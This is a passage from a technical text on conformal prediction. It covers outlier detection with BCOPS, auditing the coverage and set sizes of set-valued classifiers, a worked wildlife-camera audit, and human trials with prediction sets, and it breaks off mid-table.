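Weighting fails for inputs that the calibration distribution has no probability of producing. In a region that contains only hyenas, the density of calibration inputs is zero, so the weight is infinite. As a new input's weight grows, its share of the total weight approaches 100% and its prediction set expands to include every label. The full set is at least a sign that something is wrong, but none of its labels is correct for a hyena.

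A practical fix for infinite weights can remove this signal. In the airfoil experiment, one classifier was sometimes completely certain that an input was new, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept its p between 0.01 and 0.99, which limits every weight to 99. If 1,000 calibration examples have an average weight of 1, a hyena's share of the total weight is at most 99/1,099, or about 9%. That is below α = 0.1, so the threshold stays finite and the set may be {wolf} again.

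### A separate test for each class

Detecting a hyena requires asking of each known class whether the picture would be unusual for that class. Density-level sets do this directly. For each class k, the builder finds the density c_k that a share α of the class's members fall below. The prediction set is

C(x) = {k : f_k(x) ≥ c_k}.

With α = 0.05, the set includes "husky" unless the picture is among the 5% least typical for a husky. A picture that fails the test for every class gets an empty set, which would be the right result for the hyena.

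The separate class thresholds described in the section on calibration would still accept the hyena as a wolf, because their score is based on the class probability, which only measures how well an input fits a class compared with the other classes. To detect new classes, the score has to measure how well the input fits the class itself.

Density-level sets have the opposite weakness, because they ignore comparisons that would help separate the classes. Guan and Tibshirani show this with two simulated classes and ten measurements per example. The classes differ clearly in the first measurement, which is centred at 0 for class 1 and at 3 for class 2. The other nine are random noise with the same distribution in both classes.

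The noise hides most of the difference. In class 1, 95% of examples have a squared distance of less than about 18.3 from the class centre. For a class 2 example with a first measurement of 3, the squared distance from that centre is 9 plus the contribution of the noise, which also averages 9. More than half of such examples therefore pass the test for class 1, and most of those get both labels, although the first measurement alone would have identified their class.

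### How BCOPS uses unlabelled test data

To keep the useful comparisons and still detect new classes, Guan and Tibshirani developed BCOPS, short for balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets. It assumes that the new inputs have the density

f_test(x) = π̃_1 f_1(x) + … + π̃_K f_K(x) + ε e(x),

where π̃_k is the new share of class k, ε is the share of outliers, and e(x) is their density. An outlier here is an input from a class that is missing from the training data. The model allows label shift and new classes, but each known class has to look the same as before. Huskies photographed at night for the first time would violate it.

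BCOPS aims to include as few wrong labels as possible on the new inputs while covering each known class at a rate of at least 1 − α. The best sets come from testing each class with

v_k(x) = f_k(x) / (f_k(x) + f_test(x)),

which is low when inputs like x are much rarer in class k than among the new inputs.

Suppose 25% of new pictures show wolves and 5% show hyenas. At a typical wolf picture, let the density of wolves be 1 and that of every other animal be 0. Then v for "wolf" is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80. At picture D, let the density of hyenas be 1, that of wolves 0.01 and those of the other animals negligible. Then f_test is 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0525, and v for "wolf" is 0.01/0.0625 = 0.16. This is probably lower than v for nearly every real wolf picture, so "wolf" stays out of the set.

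Nobody knows these densities in practice, so the algorithm estimates v_k with ordinary classifiers:

1. Split the labelled training data and the unlabelled new inputs at random into two halves each.
2. For each class, use the first halves to train a classifier that tells the training examples of that class from the new inputs. Its output estimates v_k.
3. Apply this classifier to the second halves. For each new input, calculate the share of the class's training examples that score no higher than it does, counting the new input itself among them.
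4. Include the label if this share is at least α (rounded down to the nearest possible share).
5. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every new input gets a set.

Steps 3 and 4 are a conformal test, so average coverage for each known class is at least 1 − α even if the classifier from step 2 is poor. The method does not similarly guarantee that outliers get empty sets. Guan and Tibshirani prove that the sets approach the best possible ones as the data grow, but only if the classifier estimates v_k well.

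BCOPS uses the unlabelled inputs to locate the hyenas, so it needs a batch of new pictures and can't classify a single picture as it arrives. It also works less well when outliers are rare. If hyenas made up 0.5% of the new pictures in the example, v for "wolf" at picture D would be 0.57, much closer to the 0.80 for a typical wolf. When there are few new inputs, Guan and Tibshirani suggest replacing f_test with a mixture of the densities of the training and new inputs.

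### How often outliers go unlabelled

Guan and Tibshirani compared BCOPS with density-level sets and with a third method that uses the in-sample ratio f_k(x)/f(x), where f is the density of all training inputs together. This ratio equals the probability of class k given x, divided by the class's share of the training data. For each class, the ratio and the probability rank inputs in the same order, so the third method amounts to a separate cutoff on each class's probability.

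The training data had 500 examples from each of the two simulated classes described above. The test data had another 500 from each class and 500 outliers, which resembled class 1 except that their second measurement was centred at 3. The error rate was 5% per class. In the table, a prediction for a known class is accurate only if the set contains the true label and nothing else.

| Method | Outliers with an empty set | Accuracy on known classes | Coverage, class 1 | Coverage, class 2 |
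|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOPS | 84% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Density-level sets | 46% | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| In-sample ratio | 20% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Coverage is close to 95% for all three methods, so checking coverage alone would show little difference between them. The in-sample ratio misses most outliers because the second measurement doesn't help separate class 1 from class 2, so a classifier trained to separate them doesn't learn to use it. The classifiers in BCOPS do use it because many of the new inputs have unusual values for that measurement.

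The simulation was favourable to BCOPS because a third of the test inputs were outliers, and they all differed from the known classes in the same way, which made them easy to find. Outliers that were fewer and more varied would probably be harder to find.

### Fifty outliers among a thousand inputs

Two rates describe how a predictor handles outliers. The outlier abstention rate is the share of outliers that get an empty set. The false labelling rate is the share of outliers among the inputs that get at least one label.

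Suppose 50 of 1,000 new inputs are outliers, the three methods detect them at the same rates as in the simulation, and 4% of the other 950 inputs (38) also get an empty set.

| | BCOPS | Density-level sets | In-sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers with an empty set | 42 | 23 | 10 |
| Outliers with a label | 8 | 27 | 40 |
| Known inputs with an empty set | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Share of empty sets that are outliers | 53% | 38% | 21% |
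| False labelling rate | 0.9% | 2.9% | 4.2% |

The in-sample ratio labels 40 of the 50 outliers, but its false labelling rate is only 4.2% because outliers are rare. Even if every input got a label, the rate would be only 5%. With BCOPS, nearly half of the empty sets still belong to inputs from known classes, so a person who reviews the empty sets should expect to see many huskies.

A builder doesn't normally know which new inputs are outliers, so Guan and Tibshirani estimate both rates by subtraction. In the example, BCOPS returns 80 empty sets. About 4% of held-out training examples get an empty set, so known inputs account for about 38 of the 80. The other 42 must be outliers. Dividing 42 by the estimated 50 outliers gives an abstention rate of 84%.

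The hard part is estimating the number of outliers, which is 50 in this example. For each class, the method finds a region of very typical inputs where outliers should never appear, and counts how many new inputs fall there. It uses these counts, and the share of each known class that falls in each region, to estimate how many new inputs belong to each class. It counts the rest as outliers. If some outliers look like typical wolves, the method counts too many wolves and too few outliers. Estimating 45 outliers instead of 50 would raise the estimated abstention rate from 84% to 93%, making the predictor seem safer than it is.

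These estimates help a builder choose α. Lowering α makes each class's test accept more inputs, so the classifier misses fewer true labels but also assigns labels to more outliers, such as hyenas.

### Digits, network attacks and noisy labels

Guan and Tibshirani also trained the three methods on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 from MNIST and tested them on all ten digits. BCOPS handled the unseen digits 6 to 9 best, and density-level sets did worst. The in-sample ratio did better here than in the simulation because some features that separate the known digits also help identify the new ones. On the known digits, BCOPS was slightly worse than the in-sample ratio when both used the same type of classifier.

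Their other experiment used records of network connections, with several types of attack that appeared only in the test data. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, correctly labelled 99.999% of the connections from known classes but labelled more than half of the new attacks as normal. BCOPS left 97.3% of the new attacks unlabelled while correctly labelling 99.941% of the known connections, a loss of accuracy worth accepting in a security system.

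Errors in the training labels can undo much of this benefit. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (Barreto de Farias and de Castro, 2025) tested BCOPS with a growing share of the training labels replaced by random ones, in two simulations and on MNIST, again with the digits 6 to 9 as outliers. Coverage of the known classes largely held up. In the first simulation, for example, it stayed stable until about 40% of the labels were noise. But in all three experiments, the outlier abstention rate dropped significantly within the first 10% of noise and recovered only at higher noise levels.

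A likely reason is that the test for each class has to accept 95% of the examples that carry its label. If 9% of the pictures labelled "wolf" show other animals, the test can reject at most 5% of the pictures with that label, so it has to accept some that look nothing like wolves. A threshold low enough to accept those pictures probably accepts hyenas too. Barreto de Farias and de Castro suspect that the sets were growing to include most of the classes. Checking coverage would not reveal this problem, since larger sets raise coverage.

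### Two opposite meanings of an empty set

An empty set can indicate ambiguity or novelty, depending on the method that produced it. The blurred picture E had class probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20. The table compares a cutoff of 0.42 on the class probabilities with tests of how well the picture fits each class. The comparison assumes that the training data include equally blurred pictures of all four animals.

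| Picture | Cutoff on class probabilities | Separate test of fit for each class |
|---|---|---|
| D, hyena | {wolf} | empty |
| E, blurred | empty | all four labels |

The cutoff gives the empty set to the most ambiguous picture, E. The separate tests give E all four labels because it fits every class about equally well, and they give the hyena the empty set because it fits none. Someone who learned to interpret empty sets under one method would therefore misread them under the other. A team that changes methods also has to change its instructions to users.

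Separate tests do not fully remove the ambiguity. Guan and Tibshirani point out that BCOPS can return an empty set where several known classes all have high densities, because each class's density is then only a modest part of f_test. They expect this to matter little when α is small. Some familiar inputs also get an empty set only because they are atypical of their class, as the 38 known inputs in the example did.

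### Empty set or full list

A predictor can indicate that it cannot classify an unfamiliar input by returning either no labels or all of them. The better choice depends on how many of the unfamiliar inputs belong to known classes. Suppose that 70 of 100 unfamiliar pictures show known animals in odd conditions, such as a husky in a coat, and 30 show new species. Returning every label includes the true one for the 70 known animals, which an empty set would miss. Every label is false for the 30 new species, so only the empty set avoids false labels there.

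Predicting the full list of labels is suitable when the list is complete and somebody has to choose from it. Predicting the empty set is better if new classes occur and a person can examine the pictures left without labels.

Neither output shows why the predictor is uncertain. Adaptive prediction sets gave the full list for the blurred picture, even though that picture was familiar. Reporting unfamiliarity separately is probably clearer. *Conformal robust set estimation* (Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno, 2026) mentions conformal p-values, alongside empty sets, as a way to detect atypical inputs. To compute one, a builder can score how far the new input and each calibration input lie from the training data, ignoring labels. The p-value is the share of these scores, including the new input's own, that are at least as high as the new input's. Flagging an input when its p-value is at most α flags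 familiar inputs at a rate of at most α. The user would then see {husky, wolf} without a flag for B and {wolf} with a flag for D, if the score places the hyena far from the training data.

### Sets that grow when models disagree

A different approach is to make the label set larger when the model's probability estimates are themselves uncertain. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) note that a single list of class probabilities cannot show how far those estimates may be from the truth. They call this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. They represent it with a credal set, the same kind of set of probability distributions that credal classifiers start from. An ensemble of models can provide this set.

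The method searches for the smallest prediction set that reaches the chosen coverage under every distribution in the credal set. Suppose the distributions put the probability of husky between 0.6 and 0.7, wolf between 0.3 and 0.4, and coyote between 0 and 0.1. Then {husky, wolf} has a probability of at least 0.9 under all of them, which is enough for α = 0.1. The method also requires that the prediction set never grow when the credal set shrinks to a subset of itself, so that gaining knowledge cannot make the output vaguer.

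When all the models gave husky 0.48 and wolf 0.44, the credal rule described earlier returned {husky}, but the coverage requirement would keep both labels.

The method of Javanmardi and colleagues also differs from averaging the models. Suppose 19 of 20 models give "wolf" a probability of 0.95 for a picture, and the last gives "fox" 0.95 and "wolf" 0.01. The average for "wolf" is just over 0.90, so a rule based on the average could return {wolf}. Under the last model, that set has only a 0.01 probability of containing the correct label, so their method must also include "fox".

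To make the sets as small as possible, the method includes labels at random with calculated probabilities. If b_k is the probability of including label k, it minimises the sum of all b_k, which is the expected set size, subject to

b_1 p_1 + … + b_K p_K ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution p in the credal set. In the example with 20 models, "wolf" and "fox" would each enter the set about 94% of the time if the 19 models give "fox" 0.01.

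If the credal set contains the true label distribution for every input, the method reaches the chosen coverage for every input. This result doesn't contradict the earlier proof that no method can guarantee such coverage for all data, because it depends on a strong assumption that Javanmardi and colleagues call unrealistic in practice. Without that assumption, they calibrate on examples with known label distributions, such as shares of annotators' votes, and get a guarantee that holds with high probability. But this guarantee again requires new inputs to resemble the calibration data.

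A larger set can still improve predictions for unfamiliar pictures of known animals, because it may include the true label that a single model would have missed. For a hyena, which is not one of the labels, a larger set only helps as a warning, and only if the models disagree. Twenty models trained on the same pictures of four animals may all give "wolf" a probability of 0.95, and the set would again be {wolf}.

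## Testing a set-valued predictor before use

A predictor can reach its target coverage exactly and still have every weakness described so far, so an evaluator needs to test more than coverage. Before testing, the evaluator should freeze the classifier, the score and the threshold, and collect labelled inputs that were not used to build the predictor.

Calibration examples can't be reused as test data. In the earlier example with 19 calibration pictures, the threshold was the 18th smallest score, so it covers 18 of those 19 pictures, or 94.7%, however bad the classifier is.

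*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) recommends testing the predictor on fresh labelled inputs, called an audit split, and making a table that counts how many inputs of each class received each possible set. Most of the rates an evaluator needs can be calculated by adding up these counts. If the evaluator picks a rate before looking at the data, the count behind it follows a binomial distribution, so exact confidence intervals are available even for small samples.

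### Coverage and its sampling error

The first number to compute is the share of test inputs whose set contains the true label. If the predictor's coverage is c, the share measured on m test inputs has a standard error of

√(c(1 − c) / m).

With 1,000 test inputs and 90% coverage, this is about 0.95 percentage points.

Coverage also varies with the calibration sample, following the beta distribution given in the section on calibration. For 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, this is Beta(901, 100), which also has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if some scores are tied, this distribution is a lower bound, so coverage tends to be higher.

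Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, combines the two sources of variation. The number of test inputs whose set contains the true label follows a beta-binomial distribution. The standard deviation of measured coverage is about 1.34 percentage points here, and would be about 3.1 with 100 calibration examples.

Suppose the measured coverage is 87.5%. That is 1.9 standard deviations below 90% if we count variation from both the calibration set and the test set, so correct code could easily produce it. But the calibration set is now fixed, so we should count only the test error when judging whether this particular predictor reaches 90%. The result is then 2.6 standard errors below 90%, and the predictor probably falls short.

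To check the code, an evaluator can pool the calibration and test data, split them at random a hundred times, and recalibrate each time. The average coverage should be very close to 90%. If it is, the shortfall comes from a calibration set that was unrepresentative by chance, and the remedy is more calibration data or a stricter threshold.

*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new arguments that split conformal prediction comes near the chosen coverage with high probability for the calibration set at hand. With a small calibration set, coverage can still fall short. Zwart simulated calibration on 100 examples at α = 0.1 and found that coverage over the next 100 inputs was below 90% in 41% of runs. Zwart's correction uses the beta distribution to find the lowest threshold for which the chance of getting a predictor with less than 90%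 coverage is at most 10%. With 100 examples, this is the 95th smallest score instead of the 91st. With the corrected threshold, coverage over the next 100 inputs was below 90% in 9.6% of runs.

The drawback is that the sets get larger. On Tox21, a collection of toxicity data with two possible labels for each of 12 tests, Zwart's correction raised the average set size from 1.41 to 1.54. An older, more cautious correction raised it to 1.78, close to returning both labels every time.

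### The distribution of set sizes

A predictor that ignores its input can pass the coverage test. The one described earlier, which returns every label 90% of the time and no label otherwise, has 90% coverage for every class, every subgroup and every input. Its large average set size would raise suspicion, but a less extreme predictor might be harder to spot.

Average set size can also be misleading. The two hypothetical predictors below both have 90% coverage and average two labels per set on 1,000 inputs.

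| | Predictor P | Predictor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sets with one label | 0 | 500, of which 450 are right |
| Sets with two labels | 1,000, of which 900 contain the true label | 0 |
| Sets with three labels | 0 | 500, of which 450 contain the true label |

P never gives a single label, so a person has to check all 1,000 inputs. Q leaves 500 inputs for a person, but it gives a single wrong label for 50 of the other 500. A team short of staff might prefer Q, while one that must never act on a wrong label would prefer P. The evaluator should therefore report what share of the sets has each size, including empty sets.

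If most sets contain nearly all the labels, the classifier or the score is probably too weak, and recalibrating at the same error rate won't help. If many sets are empty, the allowed error rate is usually high for such an accurate classifier, and the builder can lower the rate or fill the empty sets.

With two labels, a predictor may be unable to return both empty sets and sets containing both labels. Zwart considers the score of one minus the probability, with a separate threshold for each class. The two labels' scores always sum to one, so if the thresholds sum to more than one, the predictor can return both labels but never an empty set, and if they sum to less than one, it can return empty sets but never both labels. A user therefore can't get both pairs for ambiguous inputs and empty sets for unfamiliar ones from the same predictor. A small change in calibration can also switch it from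 one kind of output to the other.

### Coverage by set size, class and subgroup

Next, the evaluator breaks coverage down by set size. This exposes the predictor that ignores its input, because its full sets always contain the true label and its empty sets never do. Full and empty sets have 100% and 0% coverage for any predictor, so the informative sizes are those in between. If single-label sets have 75% coverage and three-label sets have 99%, the predictor is overconfident on the inputs to which it assigns a single label.

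Measuring coverage by class and by subgroup shows where the errors are concentrated. These measurements are much noisier than overall coverage. Coverage measured on a group of 50 inputs has a standard error of about 4.2 points, and if 20 such groups all have a true coverage of 90%, the lowest measured coverage among them will typically be around 82%. An evaluator who reports only the worst group will raise many false alarms. It is better to name a few important groups in advance and collect enough inputs for each. If a group's coverage is too low, the builder can give it its own threshold, as described in the section on calibration.

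Coverage may fail for a group that nobody thought to check. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) search for such failures by training a second classifier to predict from the input whether the set will contain the true label. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% chance, so if one does, coverage must vary between inputs.

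Their recommended measure divides the test inputs into those where the second classifier predicts coverage above 90% and those where it predicts less. It then adds up the excess in the first group and the shortfall in the second, weighted by group size. In the earlier example, 90% of inputs were easy and had 98% coverage, while the other 10% had 18%. A perfect second classifier would give

0.90 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.72 = 0.144,

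so coverage is 14.4 points away from its target on average, even though overall coverage is exactly 90%. The second classifier has to make its predictions on inputs it was not trained on, or it will find patterns in noise.

Braun and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eight input measurements, only one of which affected coverage. They compared an ordinary conformal predictor with an ideal one that had 90% coverage everywhere. Both predictors returned ranges of numbers instead of sets of labels. The ordinary predictor's coverage was off target by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With 1,500 test inputs, their measure gave 9.1 points for the ordinary predictor and −0.5 for the ideal one.

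The common alternatives did much worse. Grouping similar inputs automatically and averaging the groups' deviations gave nearly the same result for both predictors, 1.6 points for the ordinary one and 1.4 for the ideal one. Searching for the slice of inputs with the lowest coverage gave 74% for the ordinary predictor and 79% for the ideal one, wrongly suggesting a problem with the ideal predictor. Measuring coverage by set size revealed nothing because the ordinary predictor's ranges all had the same width.

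A value near zero does not prove that coverage is even, because the measure can only find failures that the second classifier learns. A weak classifier will therefore make a bad predictor look good. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, for tabular data, and suggest a strong image classifier for images.

### How often a single label is wrong

People are most likely to act without further checks when a set has one label, so the error rate among these sets should be tested separately. Zwart's results for one Tox21 test show why coverage by class is not enough. The table gives them as counts per 1,000 compounds. Class 1 is the rarer class, presumably the toxic compounds, and each class has its own threshold.

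| True class | One label, right | One label, wrong | Both labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 581 | 70 | 201 | 91.8% |
| 1 | 106 | 11 | 31 | 92.6% |

Coverage is above 90% for both classes. But of the 176 compounds given the set {1} (toxic), 106 are toxic and 70 are harmless, so the set is wrong about 40% of the time. A chemist who discarded every compound with this set would lose those 70 harmless ones. The set {0} is wrong for only 11 of 592 compounds, or about 2%.

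The cause is the difference in class size. An error rate of 8% produces many more wrong labels in a class of 852 compounds than in a class of 148. If class 1 became even rarer, {1} would be wrong more often, although coverage in each class would stay the same. The builder can lower the error rate for class 0, which turns some of the wrong {1} sets into pairs, or treat {1} as a reason to run a laboratory test rather than as a verdict.

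### Whether set size measures uncertainty

The number of labels in a set depends on the error rate and the score as well as on the input, so it does not by itself measure how uncertain the predictor is about that input. The blurred picture E, for example, got an empty set with one score and all four labels with another.

*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that set size also discards useful information. The set shows only which labels have a conformal p-value above α, while the full list of p-values shows how close each excluded label came to being included.

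They replace the largest p-value in the list with 1, then summarise the list in several ways. The simplest summary is the second-largest p-value. Another is the average base-2 logarithm of the set size over all error rates from 0 to 1. The table applies both to the 19 calibration pictures used earlier, with a new picture F. The classifier gives F husky 0.60, wolf 0.38, and coyote and fox 0.01 each.

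| Picture | Set at α = 0.1 | Second-largest p-value | Average log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear husky | {husky} | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| F, probably a husky | {husky} | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B, husky or wolf | {husky, wolf} | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| D, hyena | {wolf} | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A and F are equally certain by set size, but both summaries rank F between A and B. The hyena, however, gets exactly the same values as the clear husky. The summaries depend only on the classifier's probabilities, and Chau and colleagues state that the summaries do not separate ambiguity in the labels from the model's lack of knowledge.

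Their first experiment tested selective prediction, in which a classifier declines to label the inputs it is most uncertain about. They removed up to 90% of test images, most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. On four image collections, ranking images by the average log size gave an average accuracy 0.85 to 1.86 percentage points higher than ranking them by the best of three set sizes (at α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10).

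The comparison with the plain top probability is less favourable. With one minus the probability as the score, the average log size was ahead by more than a point on two collections, about equal on the third and slightly behind on the fourth. With adaptive prediction sets and two related scores, the top probability beat every summary in all seven combinations of images and classifier. An evaluator should therefore compare any more elaborate measure with the top probability before adopting it.

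Counting an empty set as size zero, and therefore as most certain, can make ranking by set size worse than removing images at random. In the same experiment, the classifier was right on 94.4% of CIFAR-10 images, but ranking them by set size at α = 0.10 gave an average accuracy of 89.7% because it removed the images with empty sets last.

For predictors that return ranges of numbers, Chau and colleagues prove that several common scores produce p-values that look the same for every input when their positions on the number line are ignored. No summary of the p-values without those positions can therefore distinguish easy inputs from hard ones. The width of the range can still vary between inputs and remain informative.

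### Held-out classes and shifted inputs

None of the tests so far includes an input like the hyena. To simulate one, the evaluator can leave a class out of training, calibrate on the other classes and test on the missing one. This can be repeated for several classes. The main results are the outlier abstention rate and the share of unfamiliar inputs that get a single label. Real examples of unlisted classes are better, since a left-out class may be easier or harder to notice than the unlisted classes that appear in use. The evaluator can measure coverage as usual on shifted inputs from known classes, such as night pictures.

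Chau and colleagues tested how well different uncertainty measures separate ordinary CIFAR-10 images from shifted ones. The numbers below give the percentage chance that a random shifted image gets a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would score 50.

| Shifted images | Set size, α = 0.01 | Set size, α = 0.05 | Set size, α = 0.10 | Average log size | One minus top probability |
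|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, other classes | 82.8 | 53.9 | 50.0 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs of the same classes | 57.4 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 95.4 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 94.1 |
| Artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 | 65.3 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 68.9 | 68.6 |

At α = 0.10, every set has exactly one label, so set size can't be used to detect shifted inputs. Chau and colleagues had filled the empty sets, which may have removed a useful signal. The average log size is much better than set size at the two higher error rates but only slightly better than the top probability. Set size at α = 0.01, the average log size and the top probability all separate clothing from ordinary images very well, but they are only slightly better than chance at separating out new photographs of the same classes. A good result on one kind of shift is therefore weak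 evidence that a method will work on another.

The predictor needs a separate test of whether an input resembles the training data if unfamiliar inputs often get single labels. If coverage drops on known classes in new conditions, the builder can recalibrate on labelled data from those conditions without retraining the classifier. Bates and colleagues note that their guarantee holds even when the training data come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration data match the new inputs.

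### Usefulness for the decision

The remaining test is whether the sets lead to better actions than a simpler system would. It requires a rule for what to do after each kind of set, and a loss for each kind of mistake. Zwart's table of sets and true classes then shows which action has the lowest expected loss for each set. In the Tox21 example, 60% of compounds with the set {1} belong to class 1. Discarding them all makes sense only if keeping a toxic compound is at least about two-thirds as bad as discarding a harmless one. This threshold can't be calculated from coverage alone. If no losses are available, a utility score such as u65 can replace them.

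The fairest baseline for a set-valued predictor is an ordinary classifier that sends its least certain inputs to a person. Both systems should send the same number of inputs, since any system makes fewer mistakes when people label more of them. If the classifier does equally well, the sets are worth having only if the person benefits from seeing the candidate labels. Testing that requires a trial with people.

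### A worked audit

Suppose a park wants to use the four-label predictor on its wildlife cameras. Software would log the label automatically when the set contains exactly one, and send every other picture to a ranger with the set as a shortlist. Before seeing any results, the evaluator requires 90% coverage both by day and at night, at most 5% wrong labels among the automatic entries, and at most 450 of every 1,000 pictures sent to the ranger. The audit uses 1,000 new pictures, and its results are invented for this example.

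| | All | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Sets containing the true label | 900 (90.0%) | 744 (93.0%) | 156 (78.0%) |
| Empty sets | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Sets with two labels | 340 | 228 | 112 |
| Sets with one label | 640 | 560 | 80 |
| Wrong single labels | 45 (7.0%) | 17 (3.0%) | 28 (35.0%) |

Overall coverage is exactly on target and the average set has 1.32 labels, so the predictor would look excellent if those were the only two numbers reported. Coverage by set size also looks fine, at 93.0% for single labels and 89.7% for pairs. The problem appears only at night, when coverage is 78%. With 200 pictures, the standard error at 90% coverage is 2.1 points, so 78% is far too low for chance to explain. More than a third of the single labels at night are wrong.

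The evaluator decides to recalibrate only for night pictures. For day pictures, the exact 95% interval for the share of wrong single labels ends at about 4.8%, just within the 5% limit. Recalibrating the day threshold too would lower day coverage from 93% towards 90% and could push that share above the limit.

The new night threshold requires a new audit. On 200 fresh night pictures, the sets contain the true label 181 times, or 90.5%. Only 30 sets have a single label, and two of those are wrong. The exact confidence interval for the single-label error rate runs from about 1% to 22%, which is too wide to show that the rate is below 5%. The software should therefore send every night picture to the ranger. With about 240 day pictures added, the ranger would review about 440 of every 1,000 pictures, which is a manageable number.

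Finally, the evaluator runs the predictor on 100 daytime pictures of hyenas from another park, and 70 of them get a single label. The predictor is ready to log day pictures in parks where the cameras are likely to photograph only the four listed animals. For parks with hyenas, the evaluator rejects it until the builder adds a test for unfamiliar animals and that test passes a separate audit.

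## Giving prediction sets to people who must choose one label

In the last section's audit, the ranger received sets such as {husky, wolf} but had to enter one animal in the log. Most decisions likewise require a single choice. A set leaves that choice to a person, so its value depends on whether the person chooses better with the set than with no help or with simpler help.

### A trial with three tasks and three kinds of help

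Cresswell and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with three tasks. In the first, people named the object in an ObjectNet photograph shown for 0.22 seconds. In the second, they chose the emotion that best fitted a Reddit comment from the GoEmotions dataset. In the third, they read a Wikipedia sentence from the Few-NERD dataset and decided what kind of thing a highlighted name referred to, such as an athlete or a company.

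For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw top-3 sets and 50 saw conformal sets, for a total of 450. The conformal sets came from RAPS, the score that penalises low-ranked labels. To keep coverage equal, the researchers measured how often the top-3 sets missed the true label on the calibration data, then calibrated the conformal sets to miss at the same rate. On the test data, coverage was close but not equal. For GoEmotions, the top-3 sets contained the true label 94.4% of the time and the conformal sets 91.8%.

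The table gives accuracy gains as effect sizes, which are differences between group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means the average person in the better group beat about 69% of the other group.

| Task | Labels to choose from | Top-3 over no help | Conformal over no help | Conformal over top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 20 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
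| GoEmotions | 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Few-NERD | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the difference of 0.3. In percentage points of accuracy, the advantage of conformal sets over top-3 sets can be modest. On GoEmotions, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 sets.

Conformal sets take time to read, and they did not consistently make people faster. People were clearly faster with them on Few-NERD, but on GoEmotions people without help were fastest, and most of the other differences in speed were too small to distinguish from chance.

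Two follow-up experiments with another 150 people suggest that the gain in accuracy depends on how many sets contain a single label. Cresswell and colleagues kept the GoEmotions classifier but tuned RAPS less carefully, so the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of a given size, but they saw fewer single-label sets, on which they are most accurate. On ObjectNet, replacing the classifier with a weaker one removed much of the benefit of conformal sets, again because fewer of them had one label.

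Conformal sets seem to help mainly because they are short when the classifier is confident. Cresswell and colleagues also attribute the benefit to the size of the set indicating how uncertain the classifier is. Their trial cannot separate the two explanations, because the conformal sets were both shorter on average and variable in size.

### When the classifier does better alone

The classifier's top label was right 67.2% of the time on GoEmotions and 91.1% on Few-NERD. In both tasks, this was better than people did with any kind of help, so if only accuracy mattered, it would be better to use the top label without involving people. On ObjectNet, even people without help were more accurate than the classifier, whose top label was right 83.3% of the time.

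A possible reason is that the GoEmotions and Few-NERD classifiers had trained on examples from the same collections, whereas the ObjectNet classifier had not. The "right" emotion for a comment is whatever the original annotators chose, and a classifier can learn their habits from thousands of their choices, which a newcomer can't do from 20 practice questions.

The ObjectNet averages also combine gains on some kinds of object with losses on others. People with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help on a few kinds that the classifier recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries. They usually did better where the classifier was more accurate than unaided people.

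The trial did not test inputs with several true labels or inputs from a different distribution, the two situations Cresswell and colleagues use to motivate prediction sets. They kept only the GoEmotions comments that had a single label, highlighted one name per sentence in Few-NERD, and drew the calibration and test data in the same way. Nothing in the trial resembled picture C, which shows a husky and a fox, or picture D, which shows a hyena. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, feedback that a ranger rarely gets, so they could learn how far to trust the sets.

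### Corrupted pictures and a thousand labels

The closest test of unfamiliar inputs is *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), who recruited 600 people to label ImageNet photographs. Participants had 1,000 possible labels and a tool for searching them. Each person labelled 16 pictures, 12 of which had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost.

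A quarter of the participants saw no predictions. The others saw the classifier's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a RAPS set with a target coverage of 95%. The sets listed the most probable labels first but did not show the probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues also divided the pictures by difficulty, measured by the probability the classifier gave the true label, and then by set size. On easy pictures, clean or corrupted, people did no better with sets than with the simpler displays, and sometimes did worse. On easy corrupted pictures, accuracy was 79.5% with sets, 85.7% with ten labels and 89.6% with one. On hard clean pictures with smaller sets, averaging about eight labels, accuracy was 74.2% with sets and 64.5% with ten labels, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. With sets of about 51 labels, accuracy was only 52.8%.

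Sets did best on the hard corrupted pictures.

| Display | Accuracy, smaller sets (about 30 labels) | Accuracy, larger sets (about 91 labels) | How often the display contained the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
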